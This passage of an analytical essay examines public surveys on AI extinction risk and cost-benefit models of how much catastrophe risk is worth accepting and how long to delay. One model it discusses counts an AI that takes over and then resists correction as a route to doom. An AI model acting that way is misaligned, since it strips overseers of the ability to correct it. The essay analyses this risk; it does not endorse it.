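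Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and perceived risks separately. People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of its military use, and this was the strongest predictor they found. People who saw more risk were also more supportive, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. They suggest that some respondents think in terms of strategic necessity and believe that if AI is dangerous, their own side needs to have it.

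This shows that fear of a technology need not turn people against it. It doesn't refute the affect heuristic, which concerns how ratings of risk and benefit are related, not support for weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, at least a third of respondents similarly accepted both scientific progress as a good reason to build superintelligence and extinction as a good reason not to. A single good or bad feeling about AI would not easily produce both answers.

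### Trust

Most people can't check whether an AI system is safe, so they have to decide whom to believe. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, about 26% of voters and 15% of experts thought technology companies should manage the risks of advanced AI, while more than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and NGOs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards, which suggests that they don't want companies to judge their own safety either. Neither question measures trust directly, however, because people can think a company is honest and still want outside inspectors to check its work.

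Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that people who trusted science more tended to be less concerned about AI and more supportive of developing it. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.22 points more support, also on a seven-point scale. They measured trust by asking whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. That is closer to optimism about science than to trust in the people who run AI companies, and someone could be very optimistic about science while distrusting all of those people.

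Palm and colleagues also found that people with experience of tools such as ChatGPT tended to be more supportive and less concerned, but the Rutgers survey found that daily users were about as worried as everyone else. The two surveys were about two years apart and measured worry differently. Palm and colleagues asked about eight specific possibilities, such as fake election content and robot caregivers, and adjusted for gender, education and other characteristics.

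A survey at a single point in time can't show whether trusting AI companies or using their products makes people more willing to accept AI's risks. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, and they may trust the companies because they like the products. General optimism could also raise both trust and support. To test whether trust causes acceptance, researchers could give randomly chosen groups different accounts of a company's safety record, check that the accounts changed trust, and then compare how much risk each group would accept. Even then, a poor safety record might reduce acceptance mainly by changing people's estimates of the danger rather than by lowering their trust.

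AI also complicates the usual link between trust and perceived safety, because the people who build it are among those warning about it. Someone who trusts Anthropic's researchers has a reason to take the chance of extinction seriously, while someone who distrusts the industry may dismiss the same warning as marketing, as 26% of respondents did in the Politico poll. More trust in developers could therefore make people both more worried about AI and more willing to let those developers continue.

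### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

How people react to the possibility of extinction also depends on how bad they think it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 laypeople in Britain and the United States about this. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On average, participants also considered funding work to prevent extinction more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

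The main studies adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

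In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who only counts these deaths would consider the difference between no catastrophe and 80% greater than the difference between 80% and extinction. But survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could live for a very long time, which extinction rules out. For this reason, Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

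Most participants didn't agree. Only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one found extinction uniquely bad when they read the plain version. Other randomly chosen participants read versions with one change:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
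| Survival leads to a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases are statistically significant except the American one for sterilization, which is borderline. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies at once, there is less immediate suffering to dominate the comparison.

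Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants and most of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after a direct reminder about the future. Some of them may believe that people who never exist lose nothing. The preliminary study hints at this, since participants who were asked whether a new happy person makes the world better gave an average answer close to the midpoint of the scale. Participants who got the reminder were also told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. The plain version left this out, so the reminder gave new information to anyone who had assumed humanity wouldn't recover.

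The team repeated the plain and utopian versions with Oxford students, and 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, compared with 77% in the utopian version. These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, including about a third of the students who read the plain version. The same researchers ran all of these studies, so a replication by another group would make the findings more secure.

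They also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. A specialist who warns of extinction may therefore be thinking of the loss of every future generation, while most listeners picture something about as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity.

None of the versions mentioned AI, but the utopian one resembles the future that some AI developers promise. People who believe such a future is possible may consider extinction worse because there is more to lose. The parallel is imperfect because humanity only had to survive to reach utopia in the experiment, while with AI, reaching it may require risking extinction.

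## How much risk would people accept in return for the benefits?

Pollsters usually ask people whether they fear AI or want it slowed down. They rarely state a risk and a benefit and ask whether the benefit is worth the risk. The clearest example of a survey that does this is the Survey Assessing Risks from AI 2025, for which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. Psychologist Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, presents the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The survey's technical report is dated 26 November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so respondents answered long before the warnings of September 2026.

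| What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be | 94% expect them to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support it |
| Delaying advanced AI by 50 years | A majority support it |
| Accepting a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half refuse |

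Only the question about climate change and longer lives pairs the risk with a benefit, so it comes closest to measuring risk tolerance. If half of respondents refuse a 1% risk and half accept it, the median person's limit for this benefit is about 1%. That split doesn't show how far other people's limits are from 1%. People who refused might accept 0.5% or no risk at all, and people who accepted might stop at 2% or go as high as 20%. Noetel's article also doesn't define "catastrophic" or report how many people were undecided.

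The questions about delay assume that waiting reduces the risk. Respondents were told that ten years would remove nine-tenths of it, which may be why 80% accepted a delay of that length, while only 48% of Americans chose a pause in Politico's poll. A real pause would not guarantee that reduction, and other countries might keep developing AI. The support for a 50-year delay is more surprising, because a 45-year-old would be 95 by the time it ended. People may care a great deal about safety, or they may not expect to miss advanced AI very much.

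### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than people accept?

Noetel's headline claim combines the public's answer about aviation with other people's forecasts of catastrophe. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each.

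The forecasts he cites for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 range from 2% to 12%. He doesn't show how a 2% chance becomes 600,000 deaths a year, but the calculation is fairly easy to reconstruct. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. At that threshold, a 2% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 16 million expected deaths, or about 213,000 a year over 75 years. That is only 1,400 times aviation's toll, so some of the catastrophes have to kill everyone for the figure to reach 4,000 times.

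| Step | Lower estimate | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Part of this that is extinction | 0.4% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 32 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from smaller catastrophes | 12.8 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year over 75 years | About 600,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Divided by aviation's 150 | About 4,000 | About 28,000 |

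The 0.4% is the value that gives the lower estimate of 4,000. The 3% is independent of Noetel's ratios because it comes from the AI expert estimate that Mandel cites. It gives a result close to the 30,000 that Noetel reports for experts, so the reconstruction is probably close to what Noetel did.

The ratio depends heavily on the unit. Dividing a 2% chance by 2100 by a 1-in-30-million chance per flight would give 600,000, but this compares a risk over about 75 years with a risk over a few hours. Noetel's ratio avoids this mismatch if, as in the reconstruction, both of its figures are deaths per year. But it compares AI with all the flying in the world, and most people rarely fly. Someone who takes 50 flights a year has about a 1-in-600,000 annual chance of dying in a crash. Under the lower estimate, that person's average annual chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 13,000, or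 45 times higher.

Averaging the deaths over 75 years also makes the risk of a single catastrophe look like a steady loss of life. If five airliners crashed every day, people would notice within days and governments would ground the fleet. Under the lower forecast, there is a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe happens by 2100 and a 2% chance of one that kills at least hundreds of millions of people. Noetel is therefore wrong to describe five crashes a day as the risk that Australians "currently face", because most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet and the forecast doesn't break the risk down by year. But a single enormous disaster is hardly more reassuring than daily crashes, because if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

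It is also unclear what the 94% agreed to, because Noetel doesn't say whether respondents saw the 1-in-30-million figure. If they didn't, they endorsed a familiar standard rather than a probability. Most people know that flying is very safe, but few could say whether the risk is 1 in 30 million or 1 in 300,000. The phrase "AI systems" may also have made some respondents think of chatbots or driverless cars, for which airline-level safety is a more realistic demand. It is also hard to imagine many people asking for AI to be less safe than a plane.

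Respondents don't seem to treat aviation-level safety as a firm limit. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 2,000 times as deadly as aviation, yet about half of respondents would apparently accept that risk for a large enough benefit. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both expected aviation-level safety and accepted the 1% risk. These people may see airline safety as the normal standard for a product but make an exception for something as valuable as 20 more years of life.

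Noetel's case for the comparison doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all have their own regulations, and he argues that the public expects the same for AI. He is responding to Australia's Productivity Commission, which argues that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because poorly designed rules could slow innovation. Noetel thinks a lack of trust is the bigger obstacle. In his survey, 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and 74% worry more about too little government regulation than too much. About nine in ten say safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

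He could also point out that even if the ratio were 100 times too high, AI would still be 40 times as deadly as aviation. The two would be equally deadly only if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were about 1 in 200,000. The gap should still alarm someone who thinks the 2% forecast is a bit high, though anyone who considers the forecast baseless has no reason to accept any of these ratios.

### What other trade-off studies ask

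The Australian survey appears to be the only published one that asks whether people would accept a stated probability of AI catastrophe in return for a stated benefit. Other studies ask about a related trade-off, usually between safety and innovation, without giving probabilities.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment in which respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI in a particular area. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, and applied at either the national or the international level. Respondents said which proposal they preferred and how strongly they supported or opposed each one. Because the proposals' features varied randomly and independently, researchers can estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

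Choices between safety and innovation don't show how much risk people would accept, but researchers could use the same method to measure it. One package might offer 20 more years of life with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and another might offer five more years with a 0.1% chance. From enough of these choices, researchers could estimate how many extra years of life make up for each additional percentage point of risk. They could measure willingness to pay by replacing the years with money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the highest probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate, but it doesn't survey the public.

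The format of a trade-off question makes a large difference even when the question gives no odds. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults by Talbot Mills Research in January 2026. Given a choice between strict rules, minimal rules and a balanced approach, 36% wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation" and 53% wanted balance. The pollsters then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, and support for strict rules rose to 69%.

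So campaigners could truthfully report either that most Australians want strict rules at the expense of innovation or that only about a third do, depending on which side they are on. The 69% includes many people who lean only slightly towards strictness. It is close to the 72% in Noetel's survey who said the government should prioritise managing risks over driving innovation. Many of that 72% might also have preferred a balance if the question had offered one.

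### What hypothetical answers can't show

Survey answers about accepting a 1% risk for 20 extra years of life have no real consequences, so people may say what sounds brave or responsible instead of what they would really choose. Medical researchers can compare patients' hypothetical answers with their later decisions about an operation, but there is no similar check for AI because no one gets to vote on whether to build superintelligence. We don't know whether real stakes would make people more cautious or less. A parent thinking about her children might refuse a gamble she had casually accepted in a questionnaire, while a man with a fatal illness might take one he had refused when healthy.

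Another problem is that people often respond to the general idea of a question and pay little attention to the size of the numbers in it. The survey's results on delay may be an example. A majority supported both a 10-year and a 50-year wait, though support fell from 80% to somewhere above 50%, so the length of the delay probably mattered to some people. It would also help to know how many people would support a delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4%, instead of to 0.5%. If 80% still supported it, they would be supporting "safer AI" regardless of how much the risk fell.

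Researchers could test whether people respond to the size of the risk by offering randomly assigned groups the same benefit with a risk of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. People who understand the numbers should refuse far more often at 10% than at 0.01%. If about half of every group refused, the finding that half of Australians refuse a 1% risk would mostly reflect how many people dislike gambling with humanity at any odds, rather than their view of 1% in particular. Some of them may have good reasons, such as objecting to a risk that other people impose on them, but researchers can't use their answers to set a numerical limit.

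The first figure people see can also affect their answers, an effect known as anchoring. The question about delay starts from a 5% risk, which makes 0.5% look small, but 0.5% would look reckless in a question that began with aviation's 1 in 30 million. Answer options can also act as anchors. The Harvard attendees in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* picked a range, such as 40% to 60%, while the AI researchers in the comparison survey could write any number. A list of ranges may lead people who have no idea of the probability to choose something near the middle, but most of the probabilities that matter here fall in the lowest range.

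Finally, some respondents may not believe in the benefit. In the Safe AI Campaign survey, 61% thought AI was likely to improve health outcomes through better diagnosis and treatment, while the other 39% were unsure or thought it unlikely. Many of these people would presumably find an extra 20 years of life even harder to believe. If they refuse the gamble because they expect the risk without the reward, they are answering a different question from the one asked.

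Mentioning a catastrophe may add to this disbelief, because perceived benefit tends to be lower where perceived risk is higher. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* found a correlation of −0.52 between the two across 71 possible developments in AI. The study didn't test whether raising perceived risk lowers perceived benefit. If it does, telling people about a 1% chance of catastrophe could make the promised cures seem less valuable as well as more dangerous to pursue.

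Disbelief in the stated risk can also increase acceptance. A person who finds AI catastrophe ridiculous may accept a "1% risk" because she treats it as zero. Researchers should ask respondents how likely they think the benefit and the catastrophe are, then check whether those who believe the stated figures answer differently from everyone else.

### Should public tolerance set the limit?

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100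 averages about 1 in 3,750 a year, so it would exceed the nuclear limit even if the catastrophe killed only one person.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to apply extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse it and what obstacles they face. The public can't learn from such a threshold how many deaths, at what probability, the company considers acceptable.

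Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the companies' thresholds use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The scores cover written policies rather than what companies do. But a company that never states a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has become more permissive.

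Some companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company does this, each can claim to add very little risk while the total keeps rising. A limit based on public tolerance wouldn't change just because a competitor had released a more dangerous model.

The argument for such a limit is that the public would suffer most of the harm, so it should decide how much risk is too much. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, but their expertise doesn't help them judge whether curing cancer is worth a 1% chance of that disaster. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* similarly describes regulators, rather than companies, as the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. Voters can hold an elected government accountable for its choice, but not a company's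 safety team.

One objection to basing regulation on the public's risk limit is that people's answers are too unstable. Support for strict rules in the Safe AI Campaign survey nearly doubled after one follow-up question, and few people have ever had to choose between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of catastrophe. If a regulator used the public's limit to approve or ban a model, the decision might depend on how a pollster had phrased the question. Specialists haven't settled on a limit either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which draws on answers from 166 experts and a public consultation, describes both the right thresholds and how to set them as unclear.

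How much the effect of wording matters depends on how far the risk is from the public's limit. Suppose that different wordings move that limit between 0.1% and 1%. If the risk is 10%, which is roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, it exceeds the limit under every wording. If a developer could show that the risk was 0.3%, the wording would determine whether it was acceptable. Unstable answers are therefore a good reason not to write an exact public limit into law, but a poor reason to ignore the public when developers' own estimates are far higher than anything most people say they would accept. The limit should also take account of the benefits, since one set for modest economic growth shouldn't automatically apply to a technology that ends most disease.

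A second reply is that people don't need consistent numerical preferences to have a right to refuse. A patient may be unable to say whether she would accept a 1% or a 2% risk of dying in surgery, but the surgeon still can't operate without asking her. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* applies this idea to AI more broadly, arguing that "a bargain for their agency has been struck without their consent", a complaint that would stand even if the bargain turned out well.

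However, consent is much harder to apply to a whole population. If every person could veto AI development, one refusal would stop it. If a majority decides, 51% can expose the other 49% to a danger they rejected. Refusing also affects people who didn't agree to it, including patients who might die waiting for a treatment that AI would have discovered. And a vote in Australia can't give consent for people in Brazil or Nigeria, who would face the same catastrophe.

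Citizens' assemblies are one way to get more considered answers. Organisers choose residents by lottery, give them time to question experts who disagree, and ask them to discuss the trade-off before deciding. Unlike respondents to a quick survey, participants can find out what a 1% risk means in expected deaths, challenge an unrealistic benefit, and ask what would be lost through delay. They may still change their minds a lot, as the Harvard audience did when its risk estimates rose after one event, but a change after hearing good arguments from both sides doesn't show that the final answer is worthless.

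Some people are already trying this for AI in general. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* points to efforts such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes giving more power to a council of randomly selected citizens, which would choose a small set of "constitutions" for how AI models should behave. Developers would have to adopt one to win American federal contracts. The council would have real influence over developers that want those contracts, but choosing how a model should behave is different from choosing how much risk to take in building it.

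Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a global citizens' assembly as preferable in principle but too slow, and recommends starting with a public consultation held mainly online. Speed may well matter here, but an online consultation could attract mostly people who already have strong views about AI, and if participants spend ten minutes on a form, they will give the shallow answers that an assembly is supposed to improve on.

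A citizens' body that did choose a maximum risk would still need specialists to apply it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests can measure what a model does more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe. Citizens could decide, for example, that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is too high, and evaluators would work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would carry at least that much risk. It would be unwise to let developers do this conversion, because they would have a strong incentive to favour the lowest credible estimate of the risk.

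## What risk would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

In the Australian survey, half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. One way to judge whether that is too cautious is to compare it with the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which taking a gamble is exactly as good as refusing it. The break-even risk depends on what someone counts as a gain and how much they value it, and published calculations of it range from about 1% to 97%.

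### Counting years of life

The 97% figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

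Suppose that launching superintelligence would kill everyone immediately with probability P. Launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − P > 0.029, so P must be below about 97%. The limit is this high because success would give people a life 35 times as long as the one they would be risking. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − P) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33%. The Australians were offered a gain close to these 20 years, leaving aside climate change. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life should therefore have readily accepted the 1% risk.

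Few people value years of life in such a simple way, and Bostrom's fuller models make three adjustments:

- **Discounting.** People may care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year now.
- **Diminishing value.** A person's 1,000th year may be worth less to them than their 50th. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics under which twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot.
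- **Quality.** Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer.

Discounting matters most. With a constant yearly chance of death m and a discount rate d, a person's future is worth 1/(m + d) years. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years shrink to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18 years, and the 1,400 years shrink to about 33. The prize is then less than twice as large as the stake. Bostrom's formulas give these break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching:

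| Adjustment | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| Diminishing value | 93% | 26% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | 72% | 58% |
| All three | 61% | 47% |

All of these are far above 1%. Someone whose limit was 1% in the 60-year case would have to think that 20 extra years add only about 1% to the value of the 40 they already expect, and hardly anyone values extra years so little. People who refused the Australian offer probably didn't believe they would get the extra years, or thought a catastrophe would destroy something besides their own future.

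### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, developers could delay the launch to give safety research time to reduce the risk, but some people would die waiting. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives people the longest life expectancy.

Waiting another year removes some of the risk, which helps everyone still alive. It also costs the lives of people who die that year and would have survived the launch. If r is the rate at which the risk falls and m is the yearly death rate, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

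r × P > m × (1 − P).

Bostrom sets m at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the two sides are equal when P is about 19%, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level. His exact formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
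| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is rarely worthwhile if safety research achieves almost nothing, and people don't need to wait long if it moves very fast. Long delays make sense only when the pace of research is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

The three adjustments change these delays only moderately. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Including the diminishing value of extra years raises it to about 8.5 years.

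The death rate is a bigger problem. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but in a world of 8.2 billion people it means about 560,000 deaths a day. Bostrom's own figure for actual deaths is 170,000 a day, or about 0.76% of the population a year. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about a decade instead of eight months, though it would be somewhat shorter if we accounted for people now alive getting older. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends partly on this simplification.

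He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up development before the pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests could reveal how dangerous the system was, the best plan would be to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance.

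Bostrom does not think his models justify any particular policy. A real pause could come too early, move the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

### What is more wealth worth?

The benefit in Bostrom's calculation is mostly extra years of life, while the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with higher consumption. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.

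Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of 6, or 0.06 years' worth of consumption, and a gain of 0.10, so it is worth using at first. But as people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, so another year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain of 0.10. If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 0.12 from the start, and they should never begin.

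How soon they should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them. At 2, it cuts the value to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. These are Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
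|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The table shows that two planners who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction. We can't use it to decide how long to use AI, because the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are, in Jones's words, "completely made up".

The difference is so large because, with a coefficient above 1, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Take a coefficient of 2 and a scale on which death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6. On that scale, even infinite consumption gets a person only to 7. Risking a 6 for a 7 breaks even when (1 − P) × 7 = 6, where P is the risk of death, so the break-even risk is about 14%. Jones also assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, so people would get part of that improvement anyway. This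 halves the break-even risk to 7%.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. In the longer-life version, AI halves that rate, so people live to 200 on average. The break-even risks are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
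|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For cautious people, then, doubling life expectancy is worth far more than unlimited wealth. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do, and the loss from extinction is also measured in years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Doubling life expectancy halves the death rate, which raises that value to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The gamble therefore breaks even at a 25% risk of extinction, even if incomes don't rise.

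The same model gives a break-even risk of about 8.5% for the Australian offer, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 120 years, assuming no additional growth and a coefficient of 2 or 3. This is much lower than Bostrom's undiscounted 33% but several times the 1% that half of respondents refused. Their caution would look fairly ordinary if AI only made people richer, since the most risk-averse planner in Jones's table accepts just a 1.9% risk in exchange for 10% growth.

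Jones also tries a discount rate low enough that future generations count for much more, which can raise or lower the break-even risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the break-even risk falls to 3.1% at a coefficient of 2 and to 0.9% at 3, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises above 90%, because all those future people would live longer too. These results should make us wary of quoting any one of his figures as the economist's answer.

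### Why some economists are more cautious

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025, revised 2026), reaches a far more cautious conclusion. In the preferred version of their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be brought to zero.

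One reason is that Growiec and Prettner's planner values consumption but not longer lives. They think the evidence favours a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, which caps the value of wealth, as in Jones's model. The planner also loses fairly little by refusing the gamble, because consumption would keep growing at about 1.75% a year without an AI takeover.

They also count more ways to lose. Jones's second model has a single moment of danger, and those who survive it are safe from AI. Growiec and Prettner add the possibility that an AI system takes over with good goals but later goes wrong and resists correction. Their probability of doom is

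p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ that it can't be corrected if its goals are good at first. If each is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A planner who considered only the first route would miss a third of the danger.

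With a coefficient of 1 or less, the value of wealth has no upper limit, and a rich enough future can outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

So the dispute between Bostrom and these economists is partly about attitudes to risk, but much of it is about what AI would provide. Someone who expects AI to end ageing has a reason to accept risks that would be absurd for someone who expects it to make already comfortable people richer. How likely a successful AI is to end ageing, and how soon, are empirical questions outside the scope of these models.

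### Is a ten-year delay worth it?

In the Australian survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Bostrom's accounting can be applied to this question, though he doesn't discuss it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, equal to about 7.6% of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
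|---|---|---|
| Share of people who die while waiting | 0% | 7.6% |
| Chance that the launch kills everyone else | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected share of today's people who survive | 95% | 91.9% |

The delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which prevents about 370 million expected deaths, but it also leads to 620 million deaths. By this count, the 80% chose the option with about 250 million more expected deaths.

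This depends on two large assumptions: that success would end the deaths that now occur every day, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If success prevented fewer than about 60% of those daily deaths, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the delay would avert only about 37 million expected deaths and would look much worse. The question, as Noetel reports it, includes neither assumption. Respondents who pictured AI as a source of better software had no reason to think that ten years without it would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

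The result also depends on the length of the delay and the initial risk given in the question. Even under Bostrom's accounting, a delay of up to about six years would save lives if it achieved the same reduction in risk. If the delay cut the risk by nine-tenths, ten years would be worth it whenever the initial risk was above about 8.4%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% exceeds that threshold.

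Old and young people also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. A healthy 25-year-old with a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years should want to wait, because she would have a 98.5% chance of surviving both the delay and the launch, compared with 95% if the launch happened now. An 85-year-old with a 70% chance of dying in that time should want to launch immediately, because waiting would cut his chance of survival from 95% to 30%. Waiting is better for anyone whose chance of dying within ten years is below about 4.5%, which includes most working-age adults in a rich country. Many of the Australians who supported the delay may therefore have chosen correctly for themselves, even if they accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions about the benefits.

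Self-interest can't explain support for a 50-year delay as easily. Even a 20-year-old has more than a 5% chance of dying before 70. If the question again started from a 5% risk, and we again assume that success would end ageing, the delay would shorten the expected life of nearly every respondent. People who support it must doubt the benefits or care about something other than their own survival.

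### What the arithmetic leaves out

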